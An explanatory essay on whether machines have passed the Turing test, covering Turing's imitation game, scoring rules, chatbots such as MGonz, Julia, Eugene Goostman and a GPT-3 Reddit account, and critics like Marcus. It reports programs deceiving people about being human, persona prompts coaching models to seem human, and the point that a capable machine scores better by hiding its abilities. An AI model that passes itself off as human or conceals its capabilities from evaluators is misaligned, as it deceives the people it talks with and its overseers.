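# Has online text already passed the Turing test, and does language still show general intelligence?

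## What Turing proposed and what "passing" can mean

The Turing test is a typed conversation in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human being. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, and called it the imitation game. People now disagree about whether machines have passed. Some point out that a reader online often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a post. Others reply that reading a post is different from questioning its writer, or that fooling people never measured intelligence. The disagreement is partly about words, because people use "Turing test" for several tests and several standards of success.

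### The imitation game

Turing began with a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y, and has to ask questions to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. The players type their answers so that their voices don't give them away, ideally over a teleprinter, a device that sends typed text down a wire. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper he moved to the version most people now have in mind, in which the interrogator questions a machine and a man. He called the hidden players "witnesses", and researchers still do.

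In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness waits half a minute and types 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing did not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. Witnesses may lie and boast. The interrogator may raise almost any subject, but cannot demand a physical demonstration.

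Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game because he thought the ordinary meanings of the words could not settle the question. If they could, the way to answer it would be an opinion poll, which he called absurd. Common usage also favored the answer no. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Bernardo Gonçalves, 2024) quotes an Oxford dictionary of the period that contrasted machines with beings that have life, consciousness and will, which made "thinking machine" close to a contradiction in terms. The game also appealed to Turing because it separates the intellect from the body, so a machine loses nothing by having no skin or voice.

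Turing offered the game as a criterion of thinking, though people often mistake it for a definition. As the philosopher Jack Copeland explained in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet do it so differently from a person that any interrogator would spot it. On this reading, passing is at most a sufficient condition for thinking, and failing doesn't show that a machine cannot think. Copeland compares passing to breathing unaided, which shows that a person is alive, although a person can be alive without it.

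It is less clear whether Turing wanted anyone to run the test. Gonçalves counts four versions of the game in the paper, with different pairs of players, and notes that Turing never specified basics such as the number of interrogators. He concludes that it was a thought experiment, meant to weaken readers' belief that machines cannot think. His argument has considerable merit, but Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves treats that sentence as part of the rhetoric, though it is at least as natural to read it as a plan.

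### Two forecasts and a jury

Turing's criterion is whether the interrogator can reliably tell which witness is the machine, with no numerical threshold. The 70% figure that people remember comes from a forecast. Turing wrote that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. He had in mind a machine with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (about 125 megabytes), some six thousand times that of the Manchester computer of the day.

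That was a guess about how far engineers would get by 2000. It is a strange pass mark, since an interrogator who is right seven times in ten can still tell machine from human fairly well. Turing seems to have thought the full test much harder. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot cites a 1952 radio discussion in which he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The two estimates are consistent if five minutes with an average questioner is a much easier test than unlimited questioning.

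The same radio discussion, Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), which the BBC broadcast twice that January, describes a different test, in which a jury replaces the lone interrogator. Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes it is dealing with a man. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, though Turing gave no figure for this. He added that the jurors should not be experts on machines. Proudfoot reports that Turing also allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" and let the jury ask anything.

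Turing also predicted in the 1950 paper that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves takes this to be the 70% prediction put into everyday language. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, considers the two changes separately. He argues that the use of words has changed, since people talk to programs daily, rely on their answers and no longer find "machines can think" a contradiction, but that educated opinion still does not accept that the test has been passed. Someone who says in 2026 that a machine is thinking can still expect to be contradicted, so by Turing's own wording only half of this forecast has come true.

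### Three ways to run it

In a three-party test, the form of Turing's main game, the interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side and must pick the human. The human witness gives the interrogator something to compare the machine with. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which the interrogator used a split screen with one witness in each half, knew that exactly one of them was a machine, and gave a verdict after five minutes or, in a separate run, fifteen.

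A two-party test has one witness, and the interrogator must say whether it is human. This form also goes back to Turing, who remarked that examiners already play the game with one player left out. They do so in a viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has merely learnt it "parrot fashion". The 1952 jury also seems to question one witness at a time.

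In an unwarned test, people read machine text without being told that a machine may have written it. Rapaport observes that judges "need not have to be aware" that they are judging. Someone who reads a post and takes the writer for a person has given a verdict of sorts, but a weak one, because they may never have tried to tell whether a machine wrote it.

An interrogator, unlike an ordinary reader, has been warned that the witness may be a machine and can ask it questions. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, separate these two differences with what they call a displaced test, in which people know that the witness may be a machine but only read the transcript of somebody else's conversation with it.

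The machines in recent tests are language models, programs trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, which can hold a conversation and carry out written tasks. A persona prompt is a set of instructions to sound like a particular kind of person, such as someone young who types carelessly and makes jokes. The San Diego researchers found that the same model did far better with a persona prompt than without one.

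Whether such coaching is fair depends on which of Turing's statements one reads. Gonçalves argues that a machine specially prepared for the test is not a valid player, and that nobody has therefore ever seen a practical Turing test. He relies on a lecture from about 1951 in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form its makers had chosen in advance. But Turing also allowed tricks when he discussed the test on the radio, and deliberate arithmetic errors in *Mind*. A persona prompt looks more like one of those tricks than like the prearranged education he objected to, though he never had to consider a machine that needed somebody else to tell it which tricks to use.

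### Keeping score

The usual measure in a three-party test is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Suppose 100 interrogators play one game each. If 50 pick the machine, the win rate is 50%, the rate expected from tossing coins, and they cannot tell the machine from the human. If 30 pick the machine, the interrogators were right in 70 games, so the machine has just met Turing's forecast, but its win rate is well below chance. If 70 pick the machine, the interrogators are noticing a real difference between the witnesses but mistaking it for a sign that the machine is the human.

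Small trials can make a program look better than it is. A program with a true win rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of winning at least five games out of ten, and its makers could then report that interrogators did no better than chance. It would be very unlikely to win at least half of 100 games.

In a two-party test, an interrogator who calls every witness human gives the machine a perfect score, so the machine's score should be compared with how often interrogators call real people human. If they call the machine human 50% of the time and real people human 70% of the time, they can tell the two apart to some extent, even though the 50% alone might suggest they can't.

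There is also no agreement on what score counts as a pass. Proudfoot's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three rival rules. Some writers treat the 1950 forecast as the pass mark. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. A third group compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman in the parlour game, which is the comparison Turing wrote down. A machine with a 35% win rate passes under the first rule but fails under the second. Under the third, it passes if men fool interrogators in 30% of games and fails if they do so in 45%, but few people who announce results have measured how often men succeed. Cameron Jones, who ran the San Diego experiments, told Communications of the ACM in 2024 that it was unclear what score a chatbot would need to win.

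### How the phrase came loose

Because the rules were so open, people could use the term "Turing test" to mean different things. *The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence*, a 2024 essay in *Science* by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, traces how the meaning changed. Turing had used the game to argue a philosophical point. The public came to treat it as a milestone that machines would one day reach, and then applied the phrase to almost any output that sounded human. Mitchell also told *Communications of the ACM* that people had taken the whole idea "too literally".

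People have read the test both literally and loosely. Gonçalves writes that promoters have staged practical "Turing tests" for publicity since the early 1990s. In 2014 newspapers reported that a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed, but Proudfoot and Copeland both deny that it did. Meanwhile, artificial intelligence researchers had mostly stopped using the test as a formal benchmark. Yet according to a *Science* article that the Cambridge research centre CHIA summarised in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), the test's focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes how people talk about AI.

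Some philosophers also use "Turing test" loosely. Rapaport suggests that anyone who accepts the machine-written summary at the top of a Google search has treated it as equal to a knowledgeable person's reply, and so has acted as a judge without realising it. He is right that people take machine text on trust, but this situation lacks nearly all the parts of a Turing test. Nobody is questioning a witness or trying to work out who is human, and many of the people involved know that a machine wrote the summary.

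### Three claims under one name

When people say that machines have passed the Turing test, they may mean that readers cannot tell machine text from human text in the posts, reviews and messages they ordinarily encounter. Evidence for this claim has to come from people reading under similar conditions, and from the kind of text that programs actually post online.

They may instead mean that interrogators cannot tell a machine from a person, even when they know they may be questioning a machine and can follow up on any answer that seems off. Of the things people now call passing, this is the closest to Turing's criterion. Going unnoticed by ordinary readers does not show that a program can pass in this sense, since a few good questions might expose a program that thousands of readers had scrolled past. Passing under questioning is also weak evidence that a model's everyday posts will go unnoticed,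 because a model that passes with a careful persona prompt may be easy to spot without one.

Or they may mean that anything people cannot tell from a human is intelligent. Counting how often judges are fooled cannot establish this, because the claim is about whether their verdicts are evidence of intelligence. Ben Bergen, who worked with Jones on the San Diego experiments, holds that machines have passed the test. He also holds, according to UC San Diego's account of the work, that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Turing allowed for the opposite case, a machine that thinks but that any interrogator would identify as a machine within minutes.

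## The case that online text has already passed the test

People who say that machines have passed the Turing test in practice usually point to the internet rather than to an experiment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Online, people often have only text to go on when they judge whether there is a mind behind it.
2. For any given post, a reader cannot tell whether the person named on the account wrote it, or a publicist, a hijacker or a program.
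3. If readers fail every day to pick out the programs, then programs have passed the test in practice.
4. Passing the test therefore no longer marks a special achievement.

Some people conclude from this that machines have reached Turing's milestone. Others conclude that the milestone is invalid, because programs with virtually no intelligence have passed it too. The two views are compatible. In *How my program passed the Turing Test*, the computer scientist Mark Humphrys (2008) argued that many programs had passed, many times, "and so what".

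### The blind Turing test

In *The Turing test isn't won by machines, it's lost by humans*, the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity (2018) wrote that humanity had already failed what he called the "blind Turing test". In this test, a person comes across a machine in an ordinary setting, with no warning and often without the time or inclination to question it. Even if somebody else has already exposed the machine, the next reader may not know. Merity compared the usual interrogator to the audience at a magic show, who know that the magician is about to trick them, and the ordinary reader to a pickpocket's victim.

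The pickpocket comparison explains well why unwarned readers are easier to fool. But Merity ran no experiment, so he could not say how often programs fool them. He also wrote that dropping the warning takes the test "from impossible to trivial", which makes it hard to call passing the unwarned version a milestone. Merity was worried about propaganda rather than celebrating a milestone, and he wanted people to notice how rarely they are on their guard.

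The novelist Stephen Marche made a similar case in *The Imitation of Consciousness*, published in Literary Hub in June 2021. He thought machines had solved the Turing test but left open the underlying question of whether machines can think. Marche belongs to several birdwatching groups on Facebook. He imagines an advertiser's program joining one and casually recommending a lens whenever somebody mentions long-range photographs, and he admits that he already doesn't know which members are real.

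*Have we passed the Turing test already?* (2022), a short newsletter item, later credited Marche with the stronger claim that bots routinely imitate humans on the web and often go undetected. He did write that the world was full of artificial people, but his own example is only that he cannot tell whether members of his groups are bots, which would be equally true if they were all human. To find out how often bots go undetected, someone who knows which accounts are bots has to check whether readers take them for humans.

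In January 2020, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse*, an essay on Schneier on Security, that text-generating software could already fool "most people most of the time". His best evidence is an experiment by Max Weiss, a Harvard student, who had a program write 1,000 different comments in response to a government consultation on Medicaid, the US health scheme for people on low incomes. Officials accepted them as the views of real people until Weiss told them what he had done and asked them to remove the comments. This was a proper unwarned test, because Weiss knew that a program had written the comments and the officials didn't. It was also an easy one, since nobody had asked the officials to look for machines. In 2017, another US agency had received 22 million comments on its plans for internet regulation. Perhaps half were fakes sent under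 stolen identities, and 1.3 million came from a single template with a few words changed. Schneier says that these would not have survived even a cursory look.

### Programs that passed for people

The history goes back well before language models. In February 1989 Humphrys, then an undergraduate in Dublin, put a program called MGonz online to answer chat messages while he was away. It picked out words in each message and sent back a stock reply, often an insult. It remembered nothing from one message to the next. That May a stranger at Drake University in Iowa argued with it for an hour and a half. The stranger noticed the repetition and complained that MGonz sounded like a robot, but kept looking for a human explanation, such as two people sharing the username or Humphrys having "all these silly sayings" stored on some sort of control.

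Julia, a program by Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University, went online in January 1990. It moved around text-based games in which many players typed to one another, and it gave directions, carried messages and deflected sexual advances. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) explains that Julia searched each sentence for particular strings of characters and chose a matching prepared answer. When nothing matched, it often talked about ice hockey.

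One player, whom Foner calls Barry, spent 13 days in July 1992 trying to seduce Julia. He asked several times how it could answer so fast, and once whether it was "synthetic", but each time he went back to flirting. Foner was not sure "whether Julia passed a Turing test here or Barry failed one". Another player, Lara, thought Julia was a boring person who kept talking about hockey, and wondered whether she had a condition such as Down's syndrome. Foner then interviewed Lara about Julia without telling her why. Lara talked to Julia again the same day and worked out within about ten minutes that it was a program, because it kept repeating itself. The interview had probably made her suspicious.

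Many regular players already knew that Julia was a program. When a colleague of Foner's first joined, about half the players she met warned her that Julia was artificial. Experienced players could also spot programs without talking to them. Programs usually reconnected first after a crash, so the character who had been online longest was often a program. Players using this method sometimes mistook humans for programs, including a friend of Foner's whose software reconnected him automatically.

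The psychologist Robert Epstein was fooled by a program online, even though he had directed the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges try to tell programs from people. *From Russia, with Love* (Epstein, 2007) describes the nearly four months he spent writing to "Ivana", whom he had met through a dating site. He put her clumsy English down to her being a recent immigrant, and later to her living in Russia. He became suspicious when she mentioned a walk in the park on a day when it had snowed heavily, and then ignored his questions about it. Finally he sent her a line of random letters, and she replied with another long letter about her mother.

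Epstein concluded that he had been writing to a program. The reply to his random letters shows that nobody was paying attention to his messages, but a human swindler who pasted the same romantic messages into replies to dozens of men would have answered the same way. Epstein never identified the person behind the account, so his best-known example of a bot passing for a person may not have involved a bot.

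By 2014 some writers thought that the real Turing test was happening outside the contests. The journalist Chris Baraniuk dismissed that year's announcement about Eugene Goostman because programs could win such contests with tricks like posing as a foreigner. But he argued that machines were already passing for people online. Brian Christian, who had been a human witness in the Loebner Prize, wrote in The Paris Review that contest programs had hardly improved since the early 1990s, while bots had spread through everyday life. If he is right, better conversation had little to do with the spread of bots.

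Six years later, the writing was much better. In the autumn of 2020, somebody connected GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year, to a Reddit account called thegentlemetre. *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (Cuthbertson, 2020) reports that the account answered questions for more than a week and that some of its posts got hundreds of upvotes. Speed bothered the writer Philip Winston, as it had bothered Barry 28 years earlier. Winston became suspicious because the account was posting about once a minute, according to his blog post, quoted in The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020). He read through the posts only after that, and found that they reminded him of GPT-3.

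That same year, a blogger named Porr published articles written by GPT-3 without disclosing it. The Verge reported that the blog had 26,000 visitors and that, by Porr's account, only one wrote to ask whether a machine had written the articles. This is less impressive than it sounds, since most people who suspect a blog of being machine-written don't write to the blogger.

### People behind the wrong name

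The argument also relies on cases in which a person other than the apparent author wrote the text. UPI reported in March 2009 that 50 Cent's web director, Chris Romero, had admitted to posting on Twitter for the rapper. Romero took many of the lines from old interviews, according to MusicRadar's *50 Cent and the ghosts of Twitter*, so fans were often reading 50 Cent's own words even though he hadn't typed them.

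How much this deceived people depends on what they expected. McCarthy, in *Boo*, thought nobody had believed Britney Spears wrote her own posts, but that 50 Cent's sounded authentic enough for some fans to mind that he hadn't written them. The media scholar Anne Helen Petersen, in *'We're Making Our Own Paparazzi'*, found it striking that the news shocked anyone, since ghostwriters had been writing celebrity memoirs for years.

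Hijackers are less benign. On April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce, falsely, that two explosions at the White House had injured the president. About 4,000 people shared the message before Twitter suspended the account a quarter of an hour later, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The Dow Jones fell 0.9% but quickly recovered. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the story never appeared on the agency's own news wire. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Bashar al-Assad, boasted of causing "some chaos", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fake AP tweet latest hacking claimed by pro-Assad 'army'* (2013).

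Some readers immediately recognized the message as fake. No other news agency had the story, and a report published that day, *AP Twitter account hacked, makes false claim of explosions at White House* (2013), points out that the capital letters and the use of the president's first name were unlike AP's style. People noticed the odd text and correctly concluded that a person outside AP had written it.

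Governments also pay people to post under invented names. Around the time of the 2016 US election, employees of the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg posed online as Americans who did not exist. Readers who believed them were right that a human had written the posts, but wrong about which country the writer lived in and who was paying.

In other cases people and programs work together. In 2015, publicists for the film *Ex Machina* ran a program called Ava on the dating app Tinder (Siegel, 2015, *Ex Machina marketers tricked SXSW Tinder users with a chatbot*). Users thought they were talking to a woman until the program sent them to an Instagram page that revealed the stunt. More recently, people have been asking language models to write their dating messages. Deni Ellis Béchard warns in *Scientific American* that the recipient may then fall for the AI rather than the sender.

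In the table below, the account holder is the person or organisation whose name is on the account.

| Case | Is the writer human? | Is the account holder the writer? | Is the reader deceived, and about what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia, from 1990 | No | There is no such person | Some players, about whether anyone is there |
| "Ivana" | Unknown; Epstein inferred a program | Probably no such person | Yes, about who is writing and whether she cares |
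| 50 Cent's posts, 2009 | Yes | No, though many of the words are his | Some fans, about who is typing |
| Associated Press, 2013 | Yes, by the hackers' account | No | Many readers, about the source and the news |
| Paid government commenters | Yes | There is no such person | Yes, about the writer's identity and employer |
| Ava on Tinder, 2015 | No | There is no such person | Yes, about whether anyone is there |
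| thegentlemetre, 2020 | No | There is no such person | Many readers, about whether a person is posting |
| AI-written dating messages | Partly | Only in part | Often, about whose words they are |

### From an account to a person

Premise 2 lists publicists, hijackers and programs together, but only the programs bear on whether a machine has passed for a human. When a publicist writes a star's posts, or a hacker takes over a news agency's account, a reader who thinks that a person wrote the text is correct. The reader's mistake is to infer from the name on the account that its owner wrote the post. Ghostwriting and hacking, however common, would make names online untrustworthy without showing that any machine had passed for a human.

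A reader may also be unable to tell who wrote a particular post and still be right about most posts. Marche reports Facebook's own estimate that about 5% of the site was fake. If that means five accounts in every 100, a reader who assumes they are all real will be right about 95 and miss every fake. People run some of the fakes, so the share of programs is lower still. This reader fails daily in the sense premise 3 requires, but only by assuming everyone is human, like an interrogator who gives every witness the same verdict.

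The first premise is doubtful too, because online text rarely appears on its own. Institute of Network Cultures' *Turing for the Masses* (2018) draws on the work of Douglas Guilbeault, who argued that social bots succeed mainly because of how social media sites are designed. An account with a profile picture, followers and likes looks like a person at first glance. People are up to three times as likely to accept a friend request if they have a friend in common with the sender, and a team led by Yazan Boshmaf used this when it ran a group of bots on Facebook in 2011. Some users even sent friend requests to the bots, though a bot that makes friends this way may have written almost nothing.

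### Why the humans still matter

Publicists and hijackers do help the argument indirectly. Because so many people may be behind an account, an odd message from it has many innocent explanations, which makes a program harder to detect. The stranger in Iowa attributed odd messages to a second user, Lara to a medical condition, and Epstein to an immigrant's English. A Time columnist described two young daughters who tried talking to Julia and insisted that it was a scam, with a real person typing. Their suspicion was reasonable, since Humphrys had built MGonz so that he could insert his own replies without the person at the other end being able to tell.

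Some invented figures show how strong this cover can be. Suppose a reader thinks that one account in 100 is a program, and that 20% of a program's messages sound odd, compared with 2% of a person's. After one odd message, the chance that the account is a program rises from 1% to about 9%, so it is still much more likely to be a person. If ghostwriters, hijackers and people writing in a second language raise the human figure from 2% to 4%, that chance rises to only about 5%. Readers who ignore an odd message may therefore be reasoning sensibly, but this makes programs harder to detect.

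As programs become more common, an odd message gives readers more reason to suspect one. If a reader thinks that one account in five is a program, the same odd message makes it 56% likely that a program wrote it. But a reader who then accuses the writer of being a bot will be wrong 44% of the time. People already make this kind of mistake. The New Atlantis' *Bot Anxiety* describes Americans who suspect that other Americans are partisan automata, and remarks that plenty of human beings would fail the Turing test.

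### Passed or void

Weiss's comments and the Reddit account are good evidence that programs had passed the blind test, at least on some occasions, by 2020. But MGonz and Julia had occasionally passed it thirty years earlier, so passing is weak evidence of intelligence. Unfamiliar wording could confuse Julia. MGonz brought up sex with the stranger in Iowa only because the word "there" happened to match its list of sexual words. GPT-3 could write long answers that hundreds of strangers liked. Since all three could pass, the blind test is close to useless as a measure of what a program can do.

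That is a good reason to treat the blind test as void, but a much weaker argument against tests in which the interrogator is looking for a machine. Humphrys thought surprise was crucial to MGonz's success. Most of his friends had heard about the program before they tried it, and they played with it for a while, got bored and stopped.

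## The case that nothing important has been passed

People who are unimpressed by programs that pass for human online raise two independent objections. The first is that Turing's test requires a judge to question the machine, so a program has not passed it merely because readers fail to notice that a machine wrote the text. The second is that even a real pass would show only how humanlike a machine is and how easy people are to fool.

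### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the organizers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had fooled ten of thirty judges, or 33%. This was just above the 30% threshold they had taken from Turing's forecast, and in their press release they called it a "milestone in computing history". Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who had written a book on the test, rejected the claim within days. Turing's criterion was that judges do no better than chance, and these judges had been right about two times in three. With only thirty judges, the result may also have been partly luck.

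The judges also had only five minutes for two simultaneous conversations. One of them, Luke Hunsberger, estimated that this left room for four or five exchanges with each witness. Goostman posed as a foreign teenager, which excused most of its mistakes. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered between two and four, maybe three. It later gave the same answer about an ant.

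A judge learns nothing by questioning a character whose persona excuses every bad answer. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had mocked such cover stories years before, when a program posed as a paranoid patient. He said an electric typewriter that hummed and never replied would do as well, because experts could not tell its transcripts from those of an unresponsive autistic child.

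Programs in the Loebner Prize had used similar excuses. The contests of the 1990s also limited each judge to a single topic. In The Paris Review's *Bad Connection*, Brian Christian argues that Goostman's weak English and foreign background served the same purpose as those limits. The organizers told him they had deliberately included children and non-native speakers among the judges.

Christian also thinks most commentators missed what made the result interesting. Because the judge in a side-by-side test has to choose between two witnesses, Goostman must have seemed more human to ten judges than ten real people did. That is much harder than blending into a Facebook group, where nobody has to choose between the program and a person. It gets easier if the human witness is dull or unhelpful, which is one reason the choice of human witnesses matters.

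### Longer and harder questioning

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that interrogators picked a coached GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the bar was "artificially low". He credited the researcher Toby Ord with spotting weaknesses in the study's details, and added that fooling many people for a few minutes doesn't mean a machine "could fool a trained judge for hours".

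Training helps interrogators recognize programs because programs evade questions in predictable ways. When Goostman couldn't handle a question, it changed the subject, asked its own question or made a joke. Marcus says this becomes obvious, and even irritating, to anyone who knows how such a program works. His demand for trained interrogators goes beyond Turing's average interrogator and inexpert jury, but it comes close to the unlimited questioning that Turing thought machines would fail for at least a century.

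In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether any computer would pass a test of roughly this kind by the end of 2029. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, bet that one would, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet against it. The money will go to the winner's chosen charity.

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) has three judges each question four witnesses, a computer and three humans, by typed message. Each judge spends two hours with each witness, for a total of 24 hours. The witnesses may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the witnesses from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two humans.

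The ranking rule is stricter than it looks. Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would fail up to half the time by chance, because it would be as likely as anyone else to finish in the bottom half. A session contains at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. They also don't require trained judges. A committee of three chooses the judges, with one member for each side and a third who holds a middle position.

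Kurzweil declined to claim victory when Goostman made the news, according to Business Insider India's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). In an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript* (2025), he kept to his date of 2029. He expected people to disagree for about five years over whether machines were passing, and he thought that period had begun.

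The bet is still open, with no public report of a formal session or a concession. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. In late October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a related question about when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" test, the median forecast was May 2029. If there is only an even chance of such a pass by then, 85% by the end of the same year looks high, unless the forecasters think the bet's rules are easier to satisfy.

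### What a question adds

Questioning a writer can provide evidence that reading their posts may not. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the writer is a machine. A post that a machine and a person would be equally likely to write would leave that estimate at 20%, and so would a hundred more like it.

Now let the reader ask three questions, and suppose that each answer is three times likelier from a machine than from a person. Each answer multiplies the odds by three:

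1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4

The chance rises from 20% to 43% after one answer, 69% after two and about 87% after three, when the odds are 27 to 4. Posts rarely have this effect because the writer chooses the subject and can avoid anything awkward, whereas an interrogator can ask about it directly.

Adding up the evidence from three answers works only if the answers are independent. If poor English would explain all three, the second and third add little to the first. Goostman's character was useful because it gave a judge one innocent explanation for many strange replies.

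As machines improve, their answers differ less from people's. If each answer is only 1.1 times likelier from a machine, three answers raise the interrogator's 20% to just 25%, and it takes about 35 to reach 87%. This is the best argument for long sessions. Trained judges need fewer questions because they find ones that still separate machines from people. Once the answers stop differing at all, questioning reveals no more than reading did, and the interrogator stays at 20% however long the session lasts.

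An interrogator who is wrong about how machines talk can end up further from the truth than one who asked nothing. Suppose the interrogator believes that slang is three times as likely to come from a person as from a machine, but somebody has told the machine to use slang. If the interrogator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that they are talking to a machine, three slangy answers will lower that to below 1%.

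### Hardly anyone asks

Defenders of the claim that machines have passed the Turing test in practice can answer that people online rarely get to interrogate anyone. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and expects most people's conversations with language models to be friendly. Someone chatting with a stranger about birds has no reason to test them, and would seem rude if they did. An unanswered test question would also prove little, because people ignore messages too.

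Christian thinks people have also made the job harder for themselves. They used to visit or telephone, but now they send short typed messages, which leave much less to judge by. He cites the psychologist Paul Ekman, an authority on lying, who holds that the more words a person speaks, the better the chance of telling lies from truth.

Even people who ask whether they are talking to a machine can be left unsure. In 2013 a voice that called itself Samantha West telephoned people across the United States with questions about their health care. When they asked whether it was a robot, it replied, in exactly the same tone every time, that it was a real person and that the connection might be bad. Some people concluded that it was chatbot software, while others suspected that foreign workers were listening in silence and playing recorded clips. People could tell from the replies that the voice was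 recorded, but not whether a person was choosing what to play.

The reply is right about everyday life, and it gives people good reason to worry about undetected programs even if those programs would fail under questioning. But it doesn't answer the objection. If nobody questions a program, nobody finds out how it would do, so it has not passed the test, any more than a driver whom the police never stop has passed a breath test.

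### ELIZA

Marcus says he wouldn't care all that much even if a machine did survive hours of expert questioning, because he regards the Turing test as a test of "human gullibility". The standard example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s.

ELIZA was best known for playing a psychotherapist. It searched each message for keywords, swapped the pronouns so that "my" became "your", and turned the person's words back into a question. When it found no keywords, it used a stock phrase. The role suited it because a therapist can keep a conversation going without saying much. Some people believed that it was analysing them intelligently and asked for time alone with it, according to Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*. Alan Kay, a friend and fellow computer scientist, recalled Weizenbaum's shock at how little exposure to the program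 this took.

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words look like those of someone who understands. In an example from Rapaport, a user talked to ELIZA while pretending to be Hamlet. Towards the end, the program repeated a remark from earlier in the conversation that happened to fit what the user had just typed. The user replied that this was interesting and that they had never thought of it. The user did get a new idea about the play, but had supplied it themselves.

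In October 2025, at a Royal Society meeting marking 75 years since Turing's paper, speakers argued that the ELIZA effect was a reason to retire the test. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because people are "incredibly easy to fool". The philosopher Peter Millican thought ELIZA had somewhat undermined the test by showing that deceiving people was easier than anyone expected.

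ELIZA is weaker evidence against the Turing test than the test's critics suggest. Communications of the ACM points out that ELIZA failed the test because its replies were so predictable. The people who confided in it weren't trying to work out whether it was human, and someone can want to be alone with a program while knowing it is a program.

A three-party test also gives some protection against gullible interrogators. An interrogator who thinks anything that writes fluently has a mind will think both witnesses have one, but must still choose between them. To win more than half its games, a machine has to seem more human than the people it is up against, and that kind of gullibility can't explain such a result.

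Superficial mannerisms could explain the models' success, however. Marcus points out that the successful models in the 2025 experiment had a persona prompt that told them to use slang, and that ChatGPT without one did worse than ELIZA. Half of his objection therefore still applies to the side-by-side comparison. The comparison can show that a machine is humanlike, but the reasons may have little to do with intelligence.

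### The wrong target

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that their field should stop aiming for imitation. Marcus quotes their view that passing the test "is not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence". An imitation test penalizes a machine for showing abilities that people lack.

Kurzweil, who is betting on a pass, concedes that a machine has to "dumb itself down" for the test. He told TWiT about a friend who had spent four days comparing two books. A language model then did the same job in 40 seconds and, she felt, did it better. A machine that worked like that during a test would immediately reveal that it was a machine. Past a certain level of ability, then, a machine scores better by hiding what it can do. The 2026 *Science* article that CHIA summarised also argues against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person.

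Marcus has proposed a "comprehension challenge" instead, in which a machine would have to follow a television programme as a first-time viewer does and answer questions about it. A correct answer would count even if it sounded mechanical. He estimated the cost at $25 million to $50 million, partly because the test would constantly need new questions. Reviews and analyses of a popular show appear online within hours, and a machine could copy answers from them. In April 2025 he said that nobody had fully built the test, and offered to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance.

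In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French gave a more radical reason to think that the test aims at the wrong thing. He argued that only something that had lived in the world as a human could pass a searching version of it. His interrogator asks about associations that people pick up without noticing, such as how good a name "Flugly" would be for a glamorous film star or for a child's teddy bear. Nobody has met the word before, but most people would give it to the bear. The interrogator asks a group of people such questions beforehand and then checks whether the witness's ratings resemble theirs.

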